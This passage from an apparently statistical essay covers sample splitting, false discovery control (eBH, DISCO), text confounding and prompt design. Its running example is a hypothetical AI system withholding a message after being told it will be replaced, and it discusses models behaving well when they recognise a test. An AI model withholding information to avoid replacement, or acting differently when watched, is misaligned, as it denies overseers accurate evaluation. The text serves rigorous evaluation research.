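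Their other application had text as the outcome. Survey participants read about a 28-year-old man convicted of entering the United States illegally. In one version he had never been in prison, while in the other he had served two prison sentences, one for a violent crime, and had already been deported once. Participants then explained in their own words whether he should go to prison, and a topic model sorted the explanations.

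The researchers had planned to stop after their second experiment, which had 1,299 participants. They had labelled the topics from the training set with three categories chosen in advance (prison, deport, and allow to stay). When they opened the test set, they found that some labels were wrong and that they needed more categories to describe the answers. Relabelling the topics then would have made the test set part of the search, so they ran a third experiment with another 1,094 people. Two researchers labelled the topics independently and settled their differences before anyone looked at the test data. Participants wrote more about maximum punishment and deportation when the story included a criminal history, and more often wrote that the man should be allowed to stay or that it depended on the circumstances when it didn't. The earlier experiments had found effects in the same direction,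 but the researchers couldn't have known in advance that the third would agree.

### New prompts, not only new responses

Holding back half of the data makes sense when data are scarce. A researcher studying a language model can usually generate more, so she can use all her existing runs for the search and then do new runs for the test. If she made the mistake that forced Egami and colleagues to recruit a thousand new participants, she could correct it in an afternoon.

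Which data must be fresh depends on what could have misled the search. Suppose she has 60 prompts, of which 18 give the system a goal and 6 mention a budget. As in the earlier table, the system withholds the message in 20% of runs with a goal and 1% of runs without one. Suppose also that mentioning a budget has no effect, but that by chance 5 of the 6 budget prompts also contain a goal. The system then withholds the message in about 17% of runs with a budget prompt and under 6% of the others. An overlap this large is unlikely for any one feature, but someone who codes 200 unrelated features, each present in 6 prompts, should expect one or two like it.

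If she runs the same 60 prompts another thousand times each, she will find almost exactly the same 11-point gap, which only shows that it wasn't noise in the sampling of responses. With 60 new prompts, in which budgets and goals occur independently, the gap will be zero on average. This is why Pope and colleagues, who compare the responses of two versions of a model, split their data by prompt, so that all responses to one prompt go either to the search or to the test.

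New prompts written for the same fictional company test only whether the effect holds in that company. A claim about threats in general also needs new scenarios, ideally ones that nobody tuned while looking for the effect. Whether it needs new models depends on its wording. The company in the example cares about one system, so it can test that system alone. But "language models withhold messages when threatened" is a claim about a population of models, and a thousand prompts sent to one model sample only one member of that population.

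Easy access to new data also weakens the rule that the test set may be used only once. A researcher who dislikes the result on one fresh test set can keep drawing new ones. If a feature has no effect, 14 independent tests give her a better than even chance of at least one result with $p < 0.05$. Readers can't detect the other 13 tests from the successful test's data, so she has to report every test or use a method that penalises her for failed tests, such as one described below.

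### Fixing the judge in advance

The judge's instructions define how the outcome is coded, and they leave just as much room to search for a result. A researcher who reads the test responses and then decides that a message buried as item 40 counts as withheld has chosen her outcome after seeing the results. Before the test runs begin, she therefore needs to finalize the instructions, the version of the judge model, and the score above which a response counts as a case.

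*Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) gives a procedure for experiments in which even the outcome is chosen from the data. A language model reads the training texts, labelled by treatment group, and proposes a few themes on which the groups differ, each with a scale. Researchers may then drop or rewrite themes, because a treatment can cause differences that are real but uninteresting. For example, people who attended a job-training programme will mention the programme more often. In the running example, a theme such as "refers to the replacement on Friday" would separate the two groups of responses very well without measuring withholding. Once the researchers have committed to their themes, a third party releases the test texts, and people score them without knowing which group each text belongs to.

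The paper commits to the themes but not to the whole method of finding them. According to the paper, fixing the method in advance probably wouldn't help much, since the same language model can propose different themes when run again and researchers need the freedom to throw out silly ones.

They insist on human scorers because splitting the data doesn't make a machine's scores valid. Suppose the theme is "talks about cars" and the model gives a point to any text with a vehicle in it. If the treatment made people write about boats, the test set will show a replicable difference in the car score, but the claim about cars will be false. A judge that scores terse summaries as withheld messages would mislead a researcher in the same way, however many fresh prompts she used.

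Their demonstration used 200 abstracts of econometrics papers that one team member had sorted by personal interest. It compared human and machine scoring, but it was not an experiment, because the groups came from this sorting. On causal inference, the theme that separated the groups best, the human and machine scores agreed on which group scored higher. On microeconomic content, the human scorer put the interesting papers lower than the rest (0.55 against 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 3), while the language model put them higher (0.55 against 0.38). With 100 test abstracts, both gaps could be noise, but the machine's scores alone would have given no sign of a problem.

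Human scoring of every response is expensive, and a cheaper design combines the two. The judge scores everything, people score a random subset, and the researcher subtracts the judge's average error in each group:

$$\hat\tau = \big(\bar{J}_1 - \bar{J}_0\big) - \big(\bar{e}_1 - \bar{e}_0\big),$$

where $\bar{J}_1$ and $\bar{J}_0$ are the judge's average scores with and without the treatment, and $\bar{e}_1$ and $\bar{e}_0$ are the average amounts by which the judge exceeds the human scorers in the subset. To take invented numbers, let the judge flag 13% of responses with the replacement notice and 4% without it, a difference of 9 points. In the subset, it overcounts by 4 points with the notice and by 1 point without. The corrected effect is $9 - (4 - 1) = 6$ points. An error that is equally common in both groups cancels out, so the dangerous judge is one that errs more often in one of them.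 The correction removes the judge's bias whatever its cause, and a good judge mainly reduces the amount of human scoring needed for a given precision. It does assume that the human scores are right, which is debatable for item 40.

Wibisono and Wang's method learns from the data which outcome differs most between the groups, which they describe as a search. Estimating the effect on a trait found this way, such as formality, would require a fixed rule for measuring that trait and texts that were not used to find it.

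### Looking for side effects of changing a model

The pipeline that Pope and colleagues published in May 2026 combines most of these precautions. The "treatment" is a change to the model itself, such as further training, and the aim is to find changes in behaviour that its developers didn't intend. One language model proposes a difference between the two versions. Another then reads the proposal and a single response to a prompt not used in the search. Without knowing which version wrote the response, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of one version or the other. Each test costs about nine cents, and a proposal passes if the scores separate the two versions well enough, allowing for the number of proposals tested.

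The researchers tried it on three changes. The largest was retraining a Llama model on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step. On prompts about personality and values, an average of 108 out of 135 proposed differences passed. In another test, the researchers overwrote ten facts in a model, and 41 of 135 proposed differences passed. This model tended to bring up the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union whatever the question, and one of the overwritten facts concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. A conventional test in which models answer yes or no to statements about themselves had shown almost no change.

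The third model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 proposals passed, so the pipeline can return an empty list. On another set of prompts, about particular people and groups, about 10 of 50 proposals passed because the model now left blanks or got facts wrong. An empty list therefore applies only to the prompts that produced it.

A proposal can pass without being true in every detail. One that passed was that the retrained model reasons in steps, stresses ethical limits, admits to being an AI and values transparency, while the original drifts off topic and contradicts itself. The scorer can tell the two models apart even if only some of this is right. A researcher would have to test each clause separately to find out which parts are. The authors likewise treat a validated description as a useful sign of a difference, not as an account of its cause.

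### Automated investigators and false discoveries

Madras and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, measured how much difference a separate test makes. In November 2026 they published a comparison of five ways for one language model to investigate another. The simplest is to ask the target model to describe its own behaviour. The most elaborate is to send several batches of queries, keep a research log and use the results of each batch to plan the next. None of the five included a statistical test. The investigators looked for patterns such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or descriptions of a cat that make an image model draw it in a particular colour.

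Nobody has a list of the true patterns, so the team sent 100 new queries for every reported pattern and estimated from the results how many were false. The false discovery rates mentioned earlier, about 0.4 or more for every method, are averages over all the tasks, and the rates for single tasks varied widely. The investigator with the research log had a rate of 0.14 when it looked for topics on which a model answers without hedging, and 0.71 when it looked for activities that an image model shows people doing with their right hand. Asking the target about itself worked worst. One image model's description of itself led to the claim that it would fail to mirror dense patterns correctly at least 90% of the time, but it mirrored 99 out of 100 correctly.

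The team then gave each method half of its query budget for the search and kept the other half for testing the findings. They used a procedure called eBH to decide which findings to keep. The false discovery rate fell to around the target of 0.1, though it stayed above it on a few tasks, where the team suspects that some claims were too vague to test properly. The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average, partly because the search had fewer queries and partly because eBH is strict.

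### How eBH decides

The procedure uses e-values, which measure evidence and are easiest to understand as the result of a bet. Someone starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis of "no effect", on terms that give her no profit on average if the hypothesis is true. The e-value is the money she ends up with. If she ends up with 100 dollars, either she was very lucky or there is an effect. Formally, an e-value is never negative and has a mean of at most 1 when there is no effect.

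Madras and colleagues turn the p-value $p$ of an ordinary test into an e-value with the formula

$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1},$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher picks beforehand. With $\kappa = 0.5$ this becomes $E = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7, a small loss.

Suppose an investigator tests $K$ hypotheses with a target false discovery rate of $\alpha$. The eBH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(\alpha k)$, and accepts the top $k$ findings. The table below gives the thresholds for ten hypotheses, a target of 0.1 and $\kappa = 0.5$. The last column gives the thresholds for the older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works directly with p-values and which Pope and colleagues used.

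| Findings accepted | e-value the weakest one needs | Equivalent p-value | p-value under Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.000025 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.000625 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.10 |

A lone finding thus needs $p \le 0.000025$, but the fifth of five needs only $p \le 0.000625$. The threshold is looser for the longer list because one false finding makes up only a fifth of a list of five, but all of a list of one.

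The proof is short. If the procedure accepts $k$ findings, each has an e-value $E$ of at least $K/(\alpha k)$, so $1/k$ is at most $\alpha E/K$. Each false finding adds $1/k$ to the share of false findings, so that share is at most $\alpha/K$ times the sum of the e-values of all hypotheses with no effect. There are at most $K$ such hypotheses, and each has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected share is at most $\alpha$.

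This argument doesn't require the hypotheses to be independent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the quantities are related. An investigator might propose "withholds more when the prompt mentions a budget" and "withholds more when the prompt mentions costs", and the same responses may bear on both. The ordinary guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests, but eBH's does because of its strict thresholds.

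A stricter threshold still requires many more prompts. If the replacement notice raises the rate of withholding from 4% to 12%, a one-sided test needs about 60 fresh prompts on each side for an even chance of $p \le 0.05$, and about 375 for an even chance of $p \le 0.000025$. In their experiments, Madras and colleagues used a "boosted" version of eBH that multiplies the e-values by a factor of at least 1 where the theory allows it, so their thresholds were somewhat less strict than those in the table.

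### Testing during the search

Splitting the query budget in half is crude because some hypotheses look hopeless after 20 queries and others need 100. Madras and colleagues therefore propose DISCO, a method that alternates between searching and testing. In each round it picks a new hypothesis or one already under test, draws a fresh batch of queries for it, and computes an e-value from that batch alone.

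This works because e-values from successive fresh batches can be multiplied. The bettor stakes her winnings again on each batch. With $\kappa = 0.5$, three batches that each give $p = 0.01$ take her from 1 dollar to 5, 25 and then 125. After a batch with $p = 0.5$, she loses about 30% of her money. The running product includes every batch, so a researcher can't retest a hypothesis until it passes and leave out the failures.

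DISCO also avoids an unnecessarily high threshold in eBH. eBH requires the researcher to fix $K$ in advance, because the short proof above treats it as a constant. In the recipe task, the budget was 900 queries in batches of 30, enough for 30 hypotheses. With $K = 30$, a lone finding needs an e-value of 300, even if the investigator tests only ten hypotheses. DISCO uses the number actually tested, which would lower the threshold to about 100. To keep the guarantee, it has to limit how much the test results influence that number. The part of the system that chooses hypotheses therefore receives only a rough band for each e-value and none of the target's responses, and testing of a hypothesis ends after three batches, or sooner if its e-value reaches 50. A variant gives the investigator more information but has a weaker guarantee.

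DISCO made an average of 7.1 true discoveries per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. The best of the five older methods averaged 3.0 and 2.7 with eBH, and 4.0 and 3.7 without any correction. Fewer than one in twenty of DISCO's findings failed to replicate. So it is possible to avoid the 36% loss and still get reliable results, at least when someone can choose the next query based on earlier results, which a fixed set of logs doesn't allow.

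DISCO registers a named statistical test and a baseline for each hypothesis before the first query, and keeps them unchanged in later rounds. The prompts are a weaker point, because the same investigator wrote the new queries for the replications, which also used the same target model. DISCO acknowledges that a pattern may not hold beyond one way of generating prompts. A false discovery rate of 0.1 therefore means that about nine in ten findings are true of prompts written the way the investigator writes them. Prompts about budgets written by someone else could give a different result.

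### What a split costs, and what it leaves alone

Splitting a fixed data set mainly reduces precision. Halving the data makes the standard error about 41% larger, and it can leave hardly any cases of a rare behaviour. The company's 60 withheld messages become 30 in each half. If a tenth of the prompts mention a budget and budgets make no difference, the test set will contain about three withheld messages with a budget, and an increase to six would be hard to tell from chance. Egami and colleagues point out that the analyst can't work out the best split, because she has to decide how much data the test needs before she knows what she will be testing. When runs are cheap, she can avoid most of this difficulty by paying for more queries.

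The result also depends on which texts happened to be in the training set. Another split might have led the analyst to study deadlines instead of budgets. Egami and colleagues accept this, since two teams reading the same documents would also notice different things, and an estimate for budgets is just as valid even if someone else would have studied deadlines. That seems right for a positive finding. It is less reassuring when a safety team reports finding only one feature that matters, because a second search might have found another. When studying a model, the team can repeat the discovery phase on new runs to look for other features.

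Splitting the data doesn't remove confounding. In the example with 60 prompts, goals and budgets appeared together by chance, so the pattern disappeared in new prompts. But if managers who write about budgets also tend to set goals, the same gap will appear in the training set, the test set and any new prompts those managers write. A larger test set would only narrow the interval around the confounded estimate. Egami and colleagues state that estimating a feature's effect also requires the unmeasured features either to be unrelated to it or to have no effect on the response. They acknowledge that their complaint study might violate a similar condition. Members of minorities may write about particular topics and also get slower answers from the agency or more resistance from banks, both in the 90% of complaints used for testing and in the 10% used for discovery. The researchers think the effects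 are too large for this to explain them entirely, but that is an argument about banking, and the split does nothing to support it.

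## Why randomly assigning prompts does not isolate a feature

Random assignment doesn't remove this kind of confounding either. A researcher can randomly choose one of the managers' prompts for each run, but that doesn't change what else a prompt about budgets contains. This is the central result of Fong and Grimmer's *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, which also sets out what a researcher has to assume in addition to random assignment.

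### When a simple comparison is right

The obvious way to estimate a feature's effect is the difference in means, which is the average response to texts with the feature minus the average response to texts without it. Let $Z$ be 1 for texts that have the feature and 0 for the others. Written out in terms of the unmeasured features $B$, the difference in means is

$$\sum_b E[Y(1,b)]\,\Pr(B=b \mid Z=1)\; -\; \sum_b E[Y(0,b)]\,\Pr(B=b \mid Z=0).$$

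The average effect defined earlier uses the same mean responses, but it weights both sides by $\Pr(B=b)$, the share of each version among all the texts. The difference in means weights each side by the share of each version among the texts on that side.

Fong and Grimmer prove that the two quantities are equal if the earlier assumptions hold (no interference, random assignment and overlap) and the unmeasured features are either independent of the feature of interest or irrelevant to the average response. If they are independent, each version of the rest of the text is equally common with and without the feature, so the weights on both sides equal $\Pr(B=b)$. If they are irrelevant, the weights may differ, but this doesn't change the averages because all the numbers being averaged on a given side are the same. These are also the two conditions for avoiding omitted-variable bias in regression.

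Nobody can check either condition directly, because both concern features that the analyst hasn't coded. Nor is it possible for one of them to hold for every feature anyone could define. Fong and Grimmer's counterexample is a copy of the feature with some of the labels switched. In the copy, 20% of the texts that have the feature are labelled as lacking it, and 20% of those that lack it are labelled as having it. This copy is correlated with the original and seems to affect the response.

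If the analyst switches the copy's labels at random, its apparent effect disappears among prompts that all have the original feature. But she could instead switch the labels on the fifth of the prompts with the replacement notice that led to the least withholding. The copy would still be correlated with the notice, and withholding would vary with the copy even among prompts that all contain the notice. Anyone can construct such a feature for any set of prompts that differ in how much withholding they produce.

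This is why Fong and Grimmer have to assume that the unmeasured features form one definite list. Under this assumption, a critic of a study has to name a distinct feature, such as length or tone, and give a reason to think it both accompanies the feature of interest and affects the response. Saying only that something else in the text might explain the result is not an objection to a particular study, because it applies to every study.

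### Negative advertisements

Fong and Grimmer illustrate the result with invented numbers on whether negative campaign advertisements keep people from voting. Viewers see randomly assigned advertisements, and the only unmeasured feature is whether an advertisement focuses on policy.

| Advertisement | Share of all advertisements | Turnout among viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative, no policy | 20% | 40% |
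| Not negative, policy | 40% | 50% |
| Negative, no policy | 30% | 35% |
| Negative, policy | 10% | 39% |

Negativity lowers turnout by 5 points when the advertisement has no policy focus and by 11 points when it has one. Half of all advertisements focus on policy, so negativity lowers turnout by 8 points on average.

An analyst who hasn't coded the advertisements for policy focus can compare only the two average turnouts. Three quarters of the negative advertisements have no policy focus, so their viewers' turnout is $0.75 \times 35 + 0.25 \times 39 = 36\%$. Two thirds of the other advertisements do focus on policy, so their viewers' turnout is $\tfrac13 \times 40 + \tfrac23 \times 50 \approx 46.7\%$. The estimated effect is therefore −10.7 points, a third larger than the true effect of −8 points. If half the advertisements in each group focused on policy, the averages would be 37% and 45%,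 so the error comes partly from the negative advertisements having too little policy and partly from the others having too much.

In another version of the example, 60% of the advertisements focus on policy, whether or not they are negative. The difference in means and the average effect are then both −8.6 points. The average effect has changed because the population of advertisements has changed.

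### An urgent tone

The same thing can happen with the replacement notice. Suppose the company tests its system on real prompts, drawing one at random for each run, and managers who announce a replacement tend to be in a hurry. The rest of their prompts will then more often contain urgent instructions ("I need this by nine, no delays").

| Rest of the prompt | Share of prompts without notice | Share of prompts with notice | Withheld without notice | Withheld with notice |
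|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 75% | 25% | 2% | 6% |
| Urgent | 25% | 75% | 10% | 14% |

The system withholds the message in 12% of runs with the notice and 4% of runs without it. The rates were the same in the first example, but there a coin flip decided whether to insert the notice, so the notice caused the whole 8-point difference. Here the notice adds only 4 points, whatever the tone, and the other 4 come from the urgency.

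The coin flip solved this problem by making everything outside the notice independent of it, but it couldn't separate the features inside the notice from one another. A notice might add forty words, a date, a mention of the system itself and the information that somebody in management has been reviewing software. If every run with the notice contains all of these and no other run contains any of them, the 8 points can only be attributed to all of them together.

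### Aliasing and single texts

Aliasing means that a second feature changes whenever the feature of interest changes, so their effects can't be told apart. Fong and Grimmer cite an experiment by Valenzuela and Michelson on whether appeals to ethnic or community identity raise turnout. The comparison group got a message about recycling. Only the message with the appeal encouraged people to vote and reminded them of the month of the election, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the appeal from the effects of the encouragement and the reminder.

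*From Prompts to Constructs* describes a similar case with language models, a cultural psychology study in which the prompts were in Chinese for simulated Chinese participants and in English for simulated Americans. Coding language as a separate feature would not separate its effect from that of nationality, because no simulated American was prompted in Chinese. The researchers could redefine the treatment as "nationality plus language", but that is not the treatment their theory was about.

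A study can avoid aliasing and still measure only a local effect, which is an effect that holds for a particular text. The 3 or 30 points from a single pair of prompts in the earlier table are local effects. To extend a local effect to other prompts, a researcher has to assume that the threat doesn't interact with any of the features she held constant.

Both problems are common in the 51 political science articles from 2015 to 2019 that Fong and Grimmer reviewed. Their percentages imply that about 29 articles had designs in which another feature may have been aliased with the one of interest, about 47 used a single text for each condition, and about 27 had both problems. The five conjoint experiments, which vary several attributes independently, were not open to aliasing, but all five used only one text per condition. Fong and Grimmer judged the designs, so their review doesn't show that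 the 29 articles' conclusions are wrong. They recommend writing many versions of each text, which reduces both problems.

### Consequences of the feature

Some features that accompany the feature of interest are consequences of it, and adjusting for them would remove part of its effect. For example, attacking an opponent makes an advertisement sound negative, so Fong and Grimmer treat the negative tone as part of the treatment.

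A notice of replacement can be alarming in the same way. If a researcher compares only alarming prompts with each other, she will be comparing the notice with, say, a warning about a burst pipe in the server room. If the notice works by being alarming, she will find little difference and wrongly conclude that it has no effect. She should still adjust for the urgent instructions in the table above, because the notice doesn't cause the manager's hurry.

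Fong and Grimmer would apply the rule about tone even if someone could write a negative advertisement in a positive tone. That seems too strict for replacement notices, which companies can easily write in a friendly way. A researcher may reasonably want to know the effect of the threat apart from the alarming way people usually phrase it. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes an attribute's natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect, which excludes them. Optimism, for instance, tends to occur with positive emotion, so part of its natural effect is an effect of the emotion. *Text-Transport* estimates natural effects because attributes occur together in real language. *The Confounder Trap* aims to estimate the effect of changing one attribute while keeping the rest of the text fixed.

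A company deciding whether to announce replacements in the usual way needs to know the natural effect, whereas supporting a claim about threats as such requires the isolated effect. Statistical analysis can't determine whether tone belongs to $Z$ or to $B$, so a paper has to state which classification it uses.

### Facts that the prompt leaves open

Confounding can also arise when prompts differ in only one number. Gui and Toubia's grocery test used eleven prices for each product, starting at zero. When today's price was higher, the model also gave higher answers for the past price, the rival brand's price and the number of days until the product expired. These guesses would be sensible for real shops, but in the test they confound the effect of today's price because they vary with it.

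Gui and Toubia thought that free groceries might be rare in the training data, but the demand curve kept its upside-down U shape even when they left out the zero price. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) found the same shape with GPT-4o, a larger model, which they also prompted to reason in writing before answering. At a price of zero, the model wrote that the price was probably a mistake, and the simulated customer declined to buy. This explains why purchases are low at zero, but not why they keep rising at the prices just above it.

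Gui and Toubia attribute this to ambiguity in the prompt. It can mean "what does a customer do when someone sets the price to \$8?" or "what does a customer do when the price happens to be \$8?" In the notation of causal inference, the answers are $P(Y \mid do(D))$ and $P(Y \mid D)$, where $D$ is the price and $Y$ is what the customer does. They differ whenever price is correlated with other things that affect purchases, and most training text records what prices happened to be. Gui and Toubia also prove that if two questions with different correct answers lead to the same prompt, no model can answer both correctly, because its only input is the prompt.

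The theorem applies to simulations, where the model's answer is supposed to match what people would do. When the model itself is the subject, as in the running example, there is no outside answer to compare against, but the facts the model fills in still affect how to interpret the result.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, describe the problem as a change in the simulated participant. Suppose a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. The model fills in the man's fitness after the coach has spoken, so the men in the two groups can differ in fitness even though the researcher gave them the same description.

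The researchers test for this with negative control outcomes, which are questions whose answers the treatment couldn't change in a real experiment. In one test, simulated respondents read a statement that favoured one of two answers to a political survey question. The researchers then asked about race, citizenship, party and similar attributes, each in a separate branch of the conversation. In models from several developers, including Gemma 4, the answers depended on which statement the respondent had read. The researchers suggest that models that are better at drawing inferences will drift more, but the evidence is mixed. The small Gemma 3 model barely drifted in a test about films, but drifted more than any other model in the survey test.

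People fill in unstated facts too. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and described it as either a democracy or not. Then they asked about ten background facts, such as the country's religion, wealth and oil reserves. They asked how things had been ten years earlier, so that the answers couldn't be consequences of the political system. In the simplest version of the survey, the two groups gave different answers on all ten. People who read about a democracy tended to imagine a country that was richer, whiter and more Christian.

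### Stating more facts

Stating the facts that the model would otherwise infer can help, but it can also introduce a new distortion. Gui and Toubia generated 500 simulated customers for each product, with details such as age, income and household size, and the demand curve improved but stayed wrong. For Coca-Cola, they then also fixed the price of a rival brand at \$8.26. The simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused if it cost more. Real customers often don't notice the rival's price, or care about other things. Mentioning that price had made it artificially important, an effect that psychologists call focalism. The researchers had switched off random sampling for these answers, which makes any one customer's choice more abrupt but doesn't explain why 500 different customers all changed their minds at the same price.

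Adding personal details one after another had a similar drawback. With 14 demographic facts, the simulated purchase rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. But as the researchers added further traits, such as numeracy and attitudes to the environment, the error rose again to about 20 points. Gui and Toubia think focalism may be the reason.

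The choice of facts seems to matter more than the number. When Lin and colleagues specified region, income, education and marital status in their survey test, the two groups of simulated respondents at first became less alike in several models. Adding details about religion, and then answers to questions written for the particular survey item, made them more alike. Dafoe and colleagues found that telling human readers about a country's alliances and trade reduced the differences in beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not in beliefs about its religion or oil. Stating a fact can even increase a difference in beliefs. If the story is set in the Middle East, the fact that the country is a democracy is even stronger evidence of its likely religion than it would be elsewhere.

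### Revealing the experiment

Gui and Toubia prefer to remove the ambiguity by describing the experiment in the prompt. They told the model that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer didn't know this. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large.

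Their comparison also has an aliasing problem. The old prompt told the model that it was a customer, while the new one told it that it was an expert in predicting customers' behaviour, so the improvement could come from the change of role. Kong and colleagues provide better evidence because they kept the original prompt and put a description of the study in front of it. Purchases then fell steadily from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to around 40% at the highest, and the model's written reasoning now treated a price of zero as a genuine offer.

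This remedy has a further drawback in a test of alignment. If the prompt explains that a coin flip decided whether to include the replacement notice, the system also learns that it is in an experiment. It might then behave differently, though this is an inference that the pricing studies had no reason to test. The comparison between the two groups remains fair because both get the same disclosure. But if the inference is right, the result applies only to prompts that announce a test, and the company wants to know how the system behaves in ordinary use.

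Survey researchers have looked for a similar problem among people and found little evidence of it. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and told some of them what the experimenters were hoping to find. The treatment effects stayed the same. But those participants were answering ordinary survey questions, so the result is weak evidence about a model that may have learned to behave well when someone is checking.

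A researcher can measure directly how disclosing a test changes a model's behaviour. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives models the same task in two forms, one naming the psychological experiment it comes from and the other presenting it as a routine exercise. The company could likewise run its test with all four combinations of notice and disclosure. Suppose the notice adds 8 points without the disclosure and 1 point with it. The disclosure clearly changes the notice's effect, but there are two possible explanations. It may have stopped the system from inferring other facts from the notice, as Gui and Toubia intend, or it may have led the system to behave well with or without the notice because it was being tested.

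Dafoe and colleagues propose putting the chance event into the story instead, a design they call an embedded natural experiment. In their version of the survey, an officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president dies and the army takes over, or he survives and the country remains a democracy. Because the outcome depends on where the bullet hit, respondents can infer little from it about the country's religion or wealth. The two groups' beliefs about most of the background facts differed much less than in the other versions of the survey. People were still less willing to attack a democracy, which was the main finding.

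In the running example, every prompt could say that the company has two assistants and will draw lots to decide which one to retire. The prompts would then differ only in which assistant lost, and losing a draw does not suggest that the assistant performed poorly or that the company is in trouble.

The story needs to be written carefully, though. In another of Dafoe and colleagues' experiments, employees won or lost a lottery for subsidised childcare, and winners and losers still imagined somewhat different firms. This may be because the story didn't give the odds, so winners could suppose there were many places and losers that there were few. An embedded experiment also measures only a local effect, here the effect in companies that retire software by lottery, and such an odd story might make a model treat the scene as a test.

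### When an inferred fact is a confounder

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, dispute that any of this is confounding. In a 2026 version of the paper, they describe a simulated employer who hires a dishwasher, with and without a minimum wage of \$15. The minimum wage had a larger effect on the hired worker's pay and experience when the prompt also gave a reference wage of \$12. Without that figure, the model may have inferred the usual wage from the applicants' asking wages. They expect a human manager would do the same. Since the experiment randomises the prompts perfectly in both cases, they see only the familiar problem of whether a result carries over to other settings. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, think the comparison itself is invalid.

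Both sides agree about what happens in the experiments, and specifying which effect is being estimated resolves much of the dispute. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the effect of giving people a piece of information from the effect of believing one fact while other beliefs stay the same. Random assignment is enough to estimate the effect of giving the information, which includes the effects of whatever readers infer from it. When estimating the effect of a single belief, anything else readers infer can be a confounder.

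They also offer a way to decide which beliefs should stay the same, namely those about things the fact in question wouldn't change in the real world. For example, replacing an AI system on Friday changes who will forward the messages next week, but not how much money the company lost last year. The table applies this test to four things the system might infer from the notice.

| What the system infers | Question: what does sending the notice do? | Question: what does the prospect of replacement do? |
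|---|---|---|
| Another system will take over next week | part of the effect | part of the effect |
| The company has been losing money | part of the effect | confounder |
| The system has made mistakes | part of the effect | confounder |
| The scene is a test | part of the effect only if real notices prompt the same inference | confounder |

A company deciding whether to send its notice needs the middle column, but Horton and colleagues' concern about other settings still applies. A short test prompt leaves the company's finances unspecified, while a real morning's messages may make it obvious that the company is doing well. The system would then have less reason to infer financial trouble from the notice, so the effect could be smaller than in the test.

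Claims about self-preservation belong in the right-hand column, where three of the four inferences are confounders. Negative control questions can help detect these confounders. In a separate branch of each run, the researcher could ask the system whether the company made a profit last year. If the answers are the same with and without the notice, there is much less support for the explanation that the system thinks the company is failing. Asking whether the scene is a test is less informative, because a model can register that it is being tested without saying so.

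## Designing prompts so that one feature varies

Researchers who write their own prompts can prevent much of this confounding, because they decide what else changes along with the feature. The easiest approach is to edit a single prompt. Writing many texts for each condition, or varying several features independently, takes more work but rules out more alternative explanations.

### Editing one prompt

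In the running example, the researcher could run one prompt several hundred times with the sentence "The company will replace this assistant on Friday" and several hundred times without it. The manager's instructions and the engineer's message are the same in both versions, so they can't explain a difference by themselves. Readers can see exactly what changed, which makes the study easy to criticise.

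The added sentence still changes more than the threat. The researcher can match much of the rest by adding a similar sentence to the other version, such as "The company will replace the payroll software on Friday", which has the same length, day and kind of announcement. Any difference between the versions then comes from what the company is replacing. But only one of the sentences mentions the system itself, and that might matter even without a threat.

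A single pair also gives only a local effect, which can depend heavily on the wording. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested whether models that had answered a question correctly would switch to a user's wrong answer. In the Ghanaian language Twi, one rewording of the user's message cut the rate at which the model Qwen3 chose the wrong answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. A researcher who used only one of these wordings would have concluded either that Qwen3 gives in easily or that it hardly ever does.

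### Many texts per condition

In an experiment on American support for the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, Fong and Grimmer followed their own advice to write many versions of each text. They tested whether people support the protesters more after reading that the United States had made a commitment to Hong Kong in a 1992 law. They wrote 100 versions of the commitment argument, whereas a conventional study would have compared one speech that mentions the commitment with one that doesn't. Some versions named the law, and others just called it a bill. Some gave the year, while others said "27 years ago" or named the president at the time. The versions also differed in verb tense and in whether they said the law protected Hong Kong's freedom, its autonomy or its right to govern itself.

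The researchers also wrote many versions of six other arguments from speeches in Congress, such as the protesters' bravery and the threat that China poses to American security. A computer then assembled each text from two or three arguments, which made 555,660 different texts possible. Every participant read one text and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the United States should help the protesters. The researchers ran the experiment twice.

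| | December 2019 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,983 | 2,072 |
| Effect of the commitment (standard error) | +5.23 (1.74) | +2.68 (1.23) |
| Largest effect of any other argument | −2.50 (1.86) | −2.12 (1.41) |
| Effect of the commitment, adjusted for dates | +4.74 (1.83) | +2.54 (1.16) |

The commitment raised support in both runs, and none of the other arguments had a statistically significant effect. The second estimate is about half the first, but the gap of 2.6 points has a standard error of about 2.1, so chance could easily account for it. The first run was also flawed because every text with three arguments included the commitment, so texts with the commitment tended to be longer. In the second run, the researchers randomised the number of arguments separately.

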